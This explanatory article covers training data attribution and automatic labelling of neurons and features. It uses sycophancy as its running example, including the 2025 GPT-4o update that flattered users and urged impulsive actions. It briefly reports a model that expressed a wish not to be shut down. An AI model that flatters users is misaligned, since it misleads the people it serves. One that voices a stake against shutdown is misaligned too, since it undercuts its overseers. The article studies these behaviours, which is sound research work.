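# Training data attribution and automatic labelling of neurons and features as explanations of model behaviour

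## What the two methods set out to explain

Training data attribution and automatic interpretability are two families of methods for explaining why a machine learning model behaves as it does. Most current work applies them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Training data attribution estimates how much each example in a model's training data contributed to a given output or behaviour. Automatic interpretability, or auto-interpretability, uses a language model to describe in words what some part of another model's internal computation represents. Both address the difficulty that developers choose the data and the training procedure but don't write the resulting behaviour by hand, so they can't trace odd behaviour to a line of code.

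Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a good example. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and that OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI could offer only a tentative diagnosis even though it had full access to the model and its data.

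Someone who asks why a model flatters its users may want to know which training examples caused the behaviour, or what inside the trained model produces it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, made this distinction when they observed that existing methods explained a prediction in terms of a fixed model and did not explain where the model came from. Either answer is useful without the other. If developers know which data caused the flattery, they can clean it and retrain the model. They can also try to dampen a known internal mechanism in the running model without knowing how it arose.

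### How training shapes a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. It takes in text split into short pieces, called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training relies on a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.11.

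The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. The training algorithm moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, takes the next batch of examples, and repeats. The finished parameters are the starting values plus all those steps. The source of a behaviour is hard to recover afterwards because the parameters contain no record of which example caused which step, and each step depended on where the earlier ones had left the parameters.

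Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of varied text, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on smaller, more carefully chosen material. Supervised fine-tuning uses instructions paired with good responses. Preference training, which typically comes next, uses judgements of which of two responses is better, or a reward signal derived from such judgements.

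*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference training is to blame for sycophancy in three families of small open models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. Many researchers have thought so, reasonably, because people who rate answers tend to like being agreed with. But by the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

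The answer also depends on the behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions under two kinds of pressure. In one, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every base model already shifted towards such claims, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. In the other, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason or naming an alternative. Base models largely kept their answers, and every model with further training gave way more often than its base model. So deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving way to a bare objection comes from later training.

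This second result seems to conflict with that of Yang and colleagues, who also tested rebuttals and found that base models abandoned correct answers more often than their fine-tuned versions did. But their rebuttals escalated to justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." A base model may well follow an argument but ignore a bare objection. The two groups also measured answers differently, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

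For attribution, the researcher has to define a precise query, meaning the output or behaviour whose training sources they want to find. For example, the query could be the probability that the model assigns to one particular flattering reply after one particular prompt, since "flattery" alone is too vague.

Comparing training stages can only trace a behaviour to a stage, which may contain millions of examples. Training data attribution is finer-grained. It takes a trained model, its training data and a query, and gives each training example a score, which can be used to rank the examples. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) explains that the size of a score gives the strength of the influence, and the sign shows whether the example reinforced the behaviour or worked against it. Some methods score single tokens or entire datasets instead.

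The training passages ranked as most influential for an output depend on the model. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes a query in which a model had expressed a wish not to be shut down. The top passages for a model with 810 million parameters shared strings of words with the query, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant, while those for a model with 52 billion parameters dealt with survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs.

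### Activations, neurons and features

The other question concerns how the trained model processes a text. As it does so, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. A neuron is a single unit in this network, with one activation per token, and researchers say that it fires when its activation is high. The obvious way to find out what a neuron represents is to collect the inputs on which it fires and look for what they have in common.

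Sometimes this works, and there is evidence that single neurons are special. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) counted how many distinct visual concepts matched at least one unit in a 256-unit layer of an image classifier. It then rotated the layer's axes at random, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer holds the same information, and a network can classify just as well from it, yet the count of matched concepts fell by 80%. If meaning were spread evenly over all directions, the rotation would not have changed the count.

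But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire for several unrelated things. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a single neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The leading explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting those directions overlap.

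Two neurons are enough to illustrate superposition. Their activations are a point on a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. Five directions also fit, 72 degrees apart, but neighbouring ones then interfere somewhat. The interference does little harm if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. If the first neuron's axis lies along one of the five directions, three of the five concepts raise its activation, and anyone reading that neuron alone will see them mixed together. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition itself probably carries over to real networks, but were much less sure that the neat geometry does.

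If concepts are directions, the natural move is to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a list of activations $a$ as a sum of a few items drawn from a large set:

$$a \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, $b$ is a constant offset, and $f_i$ is the strength with which direction $i$ is present in this activation. There are usually many more directions than the neurons they replace. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many non-zero strengths at once, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any one token. Each direction is a feature. Ideally, every feature corresponds to a concept that a person can understand (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *A Few Bad Neurons*), but the training does not guarantee this.

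*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the technique to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper's largest autoencoder had 34 million features. A passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog mentions features for "yeah, me too" empathy, sarcastic praise and sycophantic praise. The sycophantic praise feature is a possible answer to the second question, since it is a candidate for the part of the model that produces flattery.

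Neurons have recently regained some support as an alternative to features, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

An autoencoder's features come without labels, and 34 million of them are too many for people to label by reading examples. Automatic labelling uses a second model, the explainer, instead. The explainer receives texts on which one unit, a neuron or a feature, of the subject model (the model under study) is active. It then writes a label, a phrase or sentence describing what the unit represents. Labelling produces one label for each unit, regardless of which behaviour the label is later used to explain, whereas attribution produces a ranked list for each query.

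### Origins

Attribution has the longer history. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied how sensitive a statistical estimate is to small changes in the data, typically outliers. Adding 1,000 to the numbers 30, 31 and 32, for example, moves the mean from 31 to about 273 but the median only to 31.5. Hampel's influence curve is essentially the derivative of an estimate with respect to the data. In 2017, Koh and Liang applied the idea to deep learning, treating the trained parameters as the estimate. Their formula approximates how a prediction would change if one training point were missing, without retraining the model.

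Automatic labelling began with images. According to *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), the first method to inspect individual neurons automatically was Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues. It compared the image regions where a neuron fired with regions that people had labelled as things such as lamps, wheels or textures, and gave the neuron the label that overlapped best. A neuron that responded to something missing from the list of labels scored poorly, however clear its meaning. Hernandez and colleagues removed that restriction in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). They collected some 60,000 human descriptions of what 20,000 neurons responded to, and used them to train a captioning model that could describe new neurons in free text. The descriptions were sometimes incomplete. For example, the one for a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

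A year later, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied automatic labelling to language models. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write and score labels for the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. OpenAI published the results for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the labels scored poorly, but just over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, meaning that, according to GPT-4's scoring, they accounted for most of what made the neuron fire strongly.

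### Three tests of an explanation

A ranked list of training examples or a one-sentence label for a neuron can look convincing and be wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it matches what caused the behaviour. They cannot observe that match directly, so they test it indirectly by checking whether the explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs, whether intervening on the cause it names changes the behaviour, and whether a person can use it.

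A label's predictions are the easiest thing to check. A model reads the label and guesses where the neuron will fire in texts that the explainer has not seen. A high score does not establish the neuron's role in the computation. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. The label "fires on full stops" predicts the activations perfectly in both cases. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring label may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes only a correlation. In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report Huang and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that predicting activations is not enough and that a label also needs support from an intervention.

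Researchers usually intervene on a feature or direction by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs and watching the output. Templeton and colleagues held the sycophantic-praise feature at several times its usual strength (five times, according to United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*), and the model's replies became exaggerated. In a similar test, Yang and colleagues found a sycophancy direction by averaging the difference in activations between agreeing and disagreeing answers to 450 questions. They then added or subtracted it while the models answered 20 new prompts built around mistaken beliefs, and another model rated the sycophancy of the replies from 0 to 100. Adding the direction raised SmolLM3's average score from 23 to 49.5. It raised OLMo 3's only from 27.2 to 28, although subtracting the direction lowered it to 16.2. With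 20 prompts, the smaller shifts are hard to tell from noise, but the large ones are good evidence that the direction affects the replies.

Retraining selected neurons is another way to intervene. O'Brien and colleagues used autoencoder features to pick out the roughly 3% of neurons that best predicted sycophancy in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and trained only those. The rate of sycophantic answers fell from 90% to 50% on philosophy questions but rose from 50% to 80% on political ones. The neurons affect how the model responds to a user's opinions, but these mixed results don't justify calling them "the sycophancy neurons".

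A training data attribution method predicts how removing certain examples from the training data would have changed the model's behaviour. The direct test is to remove those examples, retrain and compare. Retraining a large model is extremely expensive, so many studies skip this test. Yang and colleagues scored training datasets by how strongly they activate the sycophancy direction, and supervised fine-tuning datasets took the top four places in every family. They call this result suggestive because they did not retrain a model without those datasets.

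An explanation can predict well and still be useless to a person because it is unreadable. Bills and colleagues worried that a model might write labels that only another model could exploit, so they checked that people also preferred the high-scoring labels. Vagueness is a more common problem, and Atkinson and Feucht note that many of the best-performing labels are extremely vague. The most convincing way to show that an explanation is useful is to complete a task with it. Koh and Liang used influence scores to find errors in a dataset. Hernandez and colleagues studied a classifier that had learned to rely on misleading captions in images. They used their labels to find neurons that responded to written text, and deleting those neurons made the classifier more robust.

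## Influence functions: estimating the effect of one training example

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is how much the query changes when the model is retrained without that example. Measuring it for every document in a dataset of a million would take a million training runs. The influence function, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning, estimates this effect from a single trained model, using only derivatives of the loss.

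### Deriving the formula

Call the training examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the parameters $\theta$, and the loss on one example $L(z, \theta)$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Every example has weight $1/N$ in this average, and removing an example $z$ reduces its weight to zero all at once. The derivation instead changes the weight gradually, by adding a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to $z$ and defining $\theta(\epsilon)$ as the parameters that minimise $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model, and setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes $z$ from the average.

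At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

The left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ varies, so its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too. At $\epsilon = 0$ this gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

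where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by $-1/N$, the change in weight that removes $z$, gives the estimated shift in the parameters. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the query $f$ gives the estimated change in the query:

$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

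Here $\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters after retraining without $z$. The right-hand side is the influence score of $z$ on the query.

The rightmost factor, $\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$, is the gradient of the loss on $z$. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so if $z$ is removed, the remaining gradients add up to $-\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$. An example that the model predicts confidently has a gradient near zero and so gets a score near zero, even if the model had to learn it from the data. Deng and colleagues list this among the criticisms of the method.

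The inverse Hessian converts the imbalance into a change in the parameters. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same imbalance moves the parameters 100 times as far in the flatter direction. High curvature usually means that many other examples also constrain that direction, so removing one has little effect. Finally, $\nabla f$ determines how much the parameter change affects the query.

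In the convention used here, a positive score means that removing the example raises the query's value. If the query is the loss on some output, a positive score marks an example that helped the model produce that output. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that Koh and Liang originally reported the effect of giving an example more weight, which flips the sign. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) follow that older convention in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, so their positive scores on a test loss mark harmful examples.

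The product $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}$ doesn't depend on the training example, so researchers compute it first, once per query, and then multiply it by the gradient of each candidate example. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) call this one of the main computational advantages over retraining in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for large models researchers have to approximate it.

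### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model is a single number $\theta$, and the loss on each example $z$ is half the squared error, $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. The average loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, 4. Removing the 10 lowers the mean to 2, so the true change in $\theta$ is $-2$.

In the formula, the gradient of the loss on the example 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, the Hessian is 1 and $N$ is 4, so the estimated shift is $-6/4 = -1.5$.

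The missing 0.5 comes from treating removal as a tiny reweighting. In this case the exact path of the minimum is easy to write down:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \frac{4 + 10\epsilon}{1 + \epsilon}$$

Its slope at $\epsilon = 0$ is 6, and the formula uses that slope all the way to $\epsilon = -1/4$. But as the 10 loses weight, the total weight of the examples falls from 1 to 3/4, and each further reduction moves the mean a little more than the last. The formula therefore underestimates the effect of removing the 10. It overestimates the effect of adding a second 10, giving 1.5 when the mean rises by only 1.2. The formula gives the same size of effect for adding and removing, but the real effects differ. With more data the error soon becomes negligible, at least for a mean. The real shift from removing an example is $N/(N-1)$ times the estimate, which is 1.33 times for four examples and about 1.001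 times for a thousand.

The query can also be the loss on the value 2. This loss is 2 when $\theta = 4$ and 0 when $\theta = 2$, so removing the 10 actually changes it by $-2$. Its gradient at $\theta = 4$ is 2, so the formula gives $2 \times (-1.5) = -3$. That would put the loss at $-1$, which is impossible for a squared error. The error arises because the formula uses a straight-line approximation that extends the slope at $\theta = 4$, while the actual loss flattens out as $\theta$ approaches 2.

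The two errors partly cancel. If we put the correct shift of $-2$ into the straight-line approximation, the predicted change is $-4$, which is too large by 2. The formula underestimates the shift, which brings the prediction back to $-3$. An influence score can therefore be more accurate than the straight-line approximation would be with the correct shift. The sign is right either way, because the 10 made the model worse at predicting 2.

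### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that $\theta^*$ is a true minimum, that the Hessian is invertible, that training has converged, and that retraining would lead to the minimum nearest to the original one. Some simple models meet all these conditions. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on two medical datasets. They added a penalty on large parameters, which gives the loss a single minimum, and the influence estimates closely matched the results of retraining.

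Neural networks usually have more parameters than they need to fit the data, which is a problem for influence functions. If we replace $\theta$ in the worked example with a sum of two parameters, $a + b$, every pair that adds up to 4 fits equally well, so the loss has a flat valley instead of a single lowest point. The Hessian is a $2 \times 2$ matrix filled with ones, which has no inverse. Where training ends in the valley depends on where it starts. Gradient descent from $(0, 0)$ reaches $(2, 2)$, and from $(3, 0)$ it reaches $(3.5, 0.5)$. A network retrained from a new random start can therefore end up far from the original for reasons unrelated to the missing example.

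Developers also tend to stop training before it converges, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The gradient is then not zero, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Inverting this negative curvature makes the estimated shift point the wrong way in those directions. Retraining to convergence without an example mixes the effect of removing it with the effect of training for longer. Deng and colleagues add that random initialisation, batch order and the limits of floating-point arithmetic can obscure the effect of one example. Averaging scores over several trained models reduces this noise but takes more computation.

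### Damping

Koh and Liang dealt with the missing inverse by damping, which means replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. This raises the curvature by $\lambda$ in every direction, which changes the inverse most in nearly flat directions. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the inverse of a curvature of 0.001 falls from 1,000 to about 9.9, while the inverse of a curvature of 10 falls only from 0.1 to about 0.099.

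In the model with two parameters, the damped formula gives an estimated shift in $a + b$ of $-3/(2 + \lambda)$ when the 10 is removed. This is close to the simpler model's $-1.5$ when $\lambda$ is very small, but only $-1$ when $\lambda = 1$. Damping makes the calculation possible but also shrinks the estimate.

Damping also changes the quantity being estimated, because it is equivalent to adding a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2$ to the loss, which keeps the new parameters close to the old ones. Bae and colleagues compare the result to retraining for only a limited number of steps from the finished model. No value of $\lambda$ is obviously correct. Deng and colleagues cite Zhang and Zhang's finding that accuracy is sensitive to $\lambda$ and degrades significantly when $\lambda$ is too small.

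A small $\lambda$ can't rescue a direction in which the curvature is strongly negative. For this reason, recent methods usually replace the Hessian itself with the Gauss–Newton matrix, as Li, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *LoRIF*:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^\top H_i J_i$$

The matrix $J_i$ records how the model's outputs on example $i$ change with its parameters, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. $G$ treats the outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters. The usual loss for next-token prediction never curves downwards as a function of the outputs, so $G$ has no negative curvature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this briefly in *Understanding AI from the Inside* by showing that, for any direction $v$, $v^\top G v$ is an average of terms $(J_i v)^\top H_i (J_i v)$, none of which can be negative. $G + \lambda I$ is therefore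 invertible for any positive $\lambda$, whether or not training has finished.

### The quantity the formula approximates

With these changes the formula always yields a number, but it may no longer estimate the leave-one-out effect. Bae and colleagues worked out where the two differ by starting with retraining from scratch and changing one condition at a time until they reached the formula used in practice.

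They first started the retraining from the finished parameters instead of random ones, then added the damping penalty. Finally, they replaced the training loss with one for which the finished parameters are already optimal, even if training stopped early. The remaining discrepancy comes from numerical approximation, through the straight-line steps and an inexact solution for the inverse. In every neural network they tried, the three changes of target accounted for most of the discrepancy and the approximations for little. For a small transformer language model, stopping training early contributed most.

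The target that results from those three changes is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. For the removal of one example $z$, it is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\, y_i(\theta^s)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ are the parameters at which training stopped, and $y_i(\theta)$ is the model's output on example $i$. The middle term pushes the loss on $z$ up, which stands in for its removal. The last term is the damping penalty. The first term uses the Bregman divergence,

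$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ as a function of the output. The divergence is the amount by which the loss at the new output exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from the old one. It is zero when the output hasn't changed and never negative, so it penalises the model for departing from its earlier predictions. Deng and colleagues accordingly describe the PBRF as a version of leave-one-out with constrained predictions.

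For squared error, the divergence is half the squared distance between the new output and the old one, so it does not depend on the original training target. Suppose that training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 had stopped early, at 5 instead of 4. Retraining to convergence without the 10 ends at 2, a change of $-3$. But $-1$ of that change would have happened anyway if training had continued on all four numbers. The PBRF, with no damping, keeps the prediction close to 5 and ends at about 3.33, a change of $-1.67$. The influence formula gives $-1.25$. The remaining difference between these two results is the same error from the tiny reweighting as before.

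Bae and colleagues trained several image classifiers on a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each classifier, they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the change in test loss predicted by influence functions with the change after retraining and the change under the PBRF. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relation.

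| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The influence estimates show no consistent relation to the retraining results, which are noisy because there were only 20 removals per network. The estimates agree strongly with the PBRF throughout, though less so on the order of the examples, with a rank correlation of 0.52 for LeNet.

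### A failure, or an answer to another question

Basu, Pope and Feizi had already compared influence estimates with retraining in neural networks, and concluded that the estimates were fragile and often erroneous. That conclusion still holds for some purposes. The claim that a model would not have produced an output without a certain document, for example, is a claim about retraining, and the correlations above do not support it. Grosse and colleagues, who applied influence functions to language models, accept that the formula matches the PBRF better than it matches retraining. They expect it to miss strongly nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that together carry out a computation).

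Bae and colleagues argue instead that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF, a different quantity from the one people assumed, and that the PBRF may be the better one to measure. It leaves out the effect of a few more rounds of training, which is irrelevant to someone who wants to know what an example contributed. Many uses also don't need an exact retraining result. To find mislabelled examples, for instance, a researcher only needs the bad examples to rank near the top, and Bae and colleagues report that the PBRF works for this.

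The leave-one-out effect isn't a reliable standard. Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that it varies greatly with the randomness of retraining and tends to miss the effects of groups of examples. If two nearly identical documents teach the same fact, removing either one alone may change almost nothing, even though the model learned the fact only from them.

We can't use the high correlations with the PBRF to choose between these readings. Bae and colleagues built the PBRF around approximations already in use, and Barez and colleagues show that the damped Gauss–Newton formula is exactly its derivative at $\epsilon = 0$. Close agreement therefore shows that the remaining numerical errors are small, but not that the PBRF captures what a researcher wants to know. Grosse and colleagues say they did not test whether it does. Researchers still commonly use the PBRF reading to justify the formula.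 For example, *Steering by Influence* (2026) presents the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF instead of an approximation to the original target.

### Bayesian influence functions

Some recent work tries to avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over nearby parameters:

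$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2\Big)$$

Parameters are more probable if they fit the training data well and lie close to the trained model, with $\gamma$ setting how close. The influence of $z$ on the query is then a covariance over this distribution. In the sign convention for removal, it is

$$\text{Cov}\big(L(z, \theta),\, f(\theta)\big)$$

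If small changes to the parameters tend to raise or lower the loss on $z$ and the loss on the query together, then both losses depend on the parameters in a similar way. Training on $z$ therefore kept the loss on the query lower, and removing $z$ should raise it.

To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues start from the trained parameters and take many small gradient steps with added noise, while the $\gamma$ term pulls the parameters back towards their starting values. At each recorded step they compute the model's losses on the training examples and the queries, and they then take the covariance of those losses across steps. Flat directions don't cause division by zero, and the method works for any differentiable model at any point in training.

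The $\gamma$ term penalises distance in the same way as damping. Kreer and colleagues prove that the leading term of their score is the damped influence function, and that the remaining terms capture more of the shape of the loss. In the example of the four numbers, setting $\gamma = 0$ makes the distribution a bell curve around 4 with variance 1/4. The score of the 10 on the loss at 2 is then about $-2.97$, compared with $-3$ from the ordinary formula, and the estimated shift in the mean is still exactly $-1.5$. A Bayesian influence function avoids the inversion, but it is still a derivative with respect to a small change in an example's weight, so it keeps the error from treating removal as a tiny reweighting.

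Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image classifier on many random subsets of CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, and measured how well each method predicted the results. Their Bayesian method performed about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the inverse curvature. It was slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse, within the margin of error, on larger ones. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small model. On a language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling well in language models.

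On the largest Pythia models compared, it ran about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so the comparison covers speed but not accuracy. The slides for a conference talk, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026), give the current limits as models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data. They also list the choice of settings as an open problem. One of these settings, $\gamma$, is part of the definition of the score, so changing it changes the quantity being estimated.

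### Rescaled influence functions

Researchers often want to know the effect of removing a whole set of examples. The ordinary formula estimates this by adding up the individual scores. This makes the set with the largest predicted effect easy to find, because it consists of the highest-scoring examples. But Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation grows sharply as more examples are removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, add that the formula tends to underestimate the effect when a model has about as many parameters as examples, or more.

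The Newton step gives a more accurate estimate by using the curvature of the data that remain after the removal. In the worked example, the total curvature of the four losses is 4, and it falls to 3 without the 10. Dividing the gradient of $-6$ by 3 instead of 4 gives the correct shift of $-2$. However, every new set of removed examples needs its own matrix inversion, and the estimated effect of removing a set is no longer the sum of the estimates for its individual examples.

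Rubinstein and Hopkins compromise by taking the Newton step for each example separately and adding the results. In logistic regression and similar models, this only requires dividing each example's ordinary estimate by $1 - h$. The leverage $h$ is the share of the curvature in the example's own direction that comes from that example. For the 10, $h$ is 1/4, so dividing by 3/4 changes the estimate from $-1.5$ to $-2$.

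Rescaling only partly corrects the estimate for a set of examples. Removing both 3 and 10 moves the mean from 4 to 1.5, a change of $-2.5$. Adding the ordinary estimates gives $-1.25$ and adding the rescaled ones gives $-1.67$, because each rescaled estimate accounts for the loss of its own example's curvature but not the other's. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their method stays close to the full Newton step when different examples act on nearly perpendicular directions. This is common in models with many parameters but impossible in this example, which has only one.

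Their experiments support this for linear classifiers. They trained logistic regression models on fixed features from five datasets of images, emails and sound recordings, and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The rescaled predictions were close to the results of actually refitting the models, while ordinary influence functions usually predicted too small an effect. They also added a mislabelled picture, such as a car labelled as a truck, to the training data. The rescaled method predicted the effect of removing it much more accurately than ordinary influence functions did.

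A better estimate of the parameters doesn't guarantee a better estimate of the change in the query's loss. With the corrected shift of $-2$, the straight-line step predicts that the loss on the value 2 will change by $-4$, which is further from the true change of $-2$ than the original estimate of $-3$. Computing the loss directly at the new parameters gives the correct change. For models other than linear classifiers, the method may need a separate inversion for each example. Rescaling also doesn't address unfinished training or multiple minima, which account for much of the mismatch in neural networks.

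## Estimating influence by retraining or by following the training run

Retraining from scratch needs none of the assumptions behind the influence formula, but a separate run for every training example takes far too much compute. Two variants need less. One trains models on random subsets of the data, so that each run gives information about thousands of examples at once. The other takes a single run and calculates how an example's effect passed from step to step. Neither requires the model to have reached a minimum of the loss.

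### Datamodels

A datamodel is a simple formula that predicts the result of training from a list of the examples used. To build one, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, picked a random half of the training set, trained a model on it, recorded its output on the query, and repeated this with many other random halves. They then fitted the formula

$$f(S) \approx w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

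where $f(S)$ is the output after training on the subset $S$. The weight $w_i$ is the score of example $i$, and estimates how much its presence adds to the output. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few examples matter for any one query.

Datamodels also detect the influence of duplicated documents, which leave-one-out misses. Suppose a model states a fact correctly if its training data includes at least one of two copies of a document. In a random half of the data, the other copy is missing about half the time, so each copy gets a weight of about 0.5. Because the formula is a sum, it predicts 1.25 when both copies are present, although the true value is 1.

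Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train, so a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day. The same classifiers could be reused for every query, because a new query only requires running them on another picture. On new random halves, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of the retrained models. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images chosen using the weights, or 0.4% of the data, made the models misclassify the image.

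This is about the best evidence an attribution method can have, but nobody can train a large language model 300,000 times. A datamodel also describes what a training procedure produces on average, so it can't explain why one particular model behaves as it does.

### The linear datamodeling score

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea behind datamodels into a test for any attribution method. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, retrains the model on each, and records the true value of the query. For each subset, the attribution method predicts the change in the query by adding up the scores of the examples left out. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and true values, usually averaged over many queries. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough to estimate the LDS.

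Suppose there are five subsets, which a method ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by their predicted effect, and that after retraining the true ranks are 1, 3, 2, 5, 4. The differences in rank are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1 (ignoring signs), so their squares add up to 4. For $n$ subsets with rank differences $d_j$, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

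A score of 1 means the method put every subset in the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one. Because only the order counts, a method can get a perfect score while predicting changes ten times too large. The subsets are also random, whereas users of attribution usually want to remove the examples with the highest attribution scores, and a method could be good at one task and bad at the other.

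### TRAK

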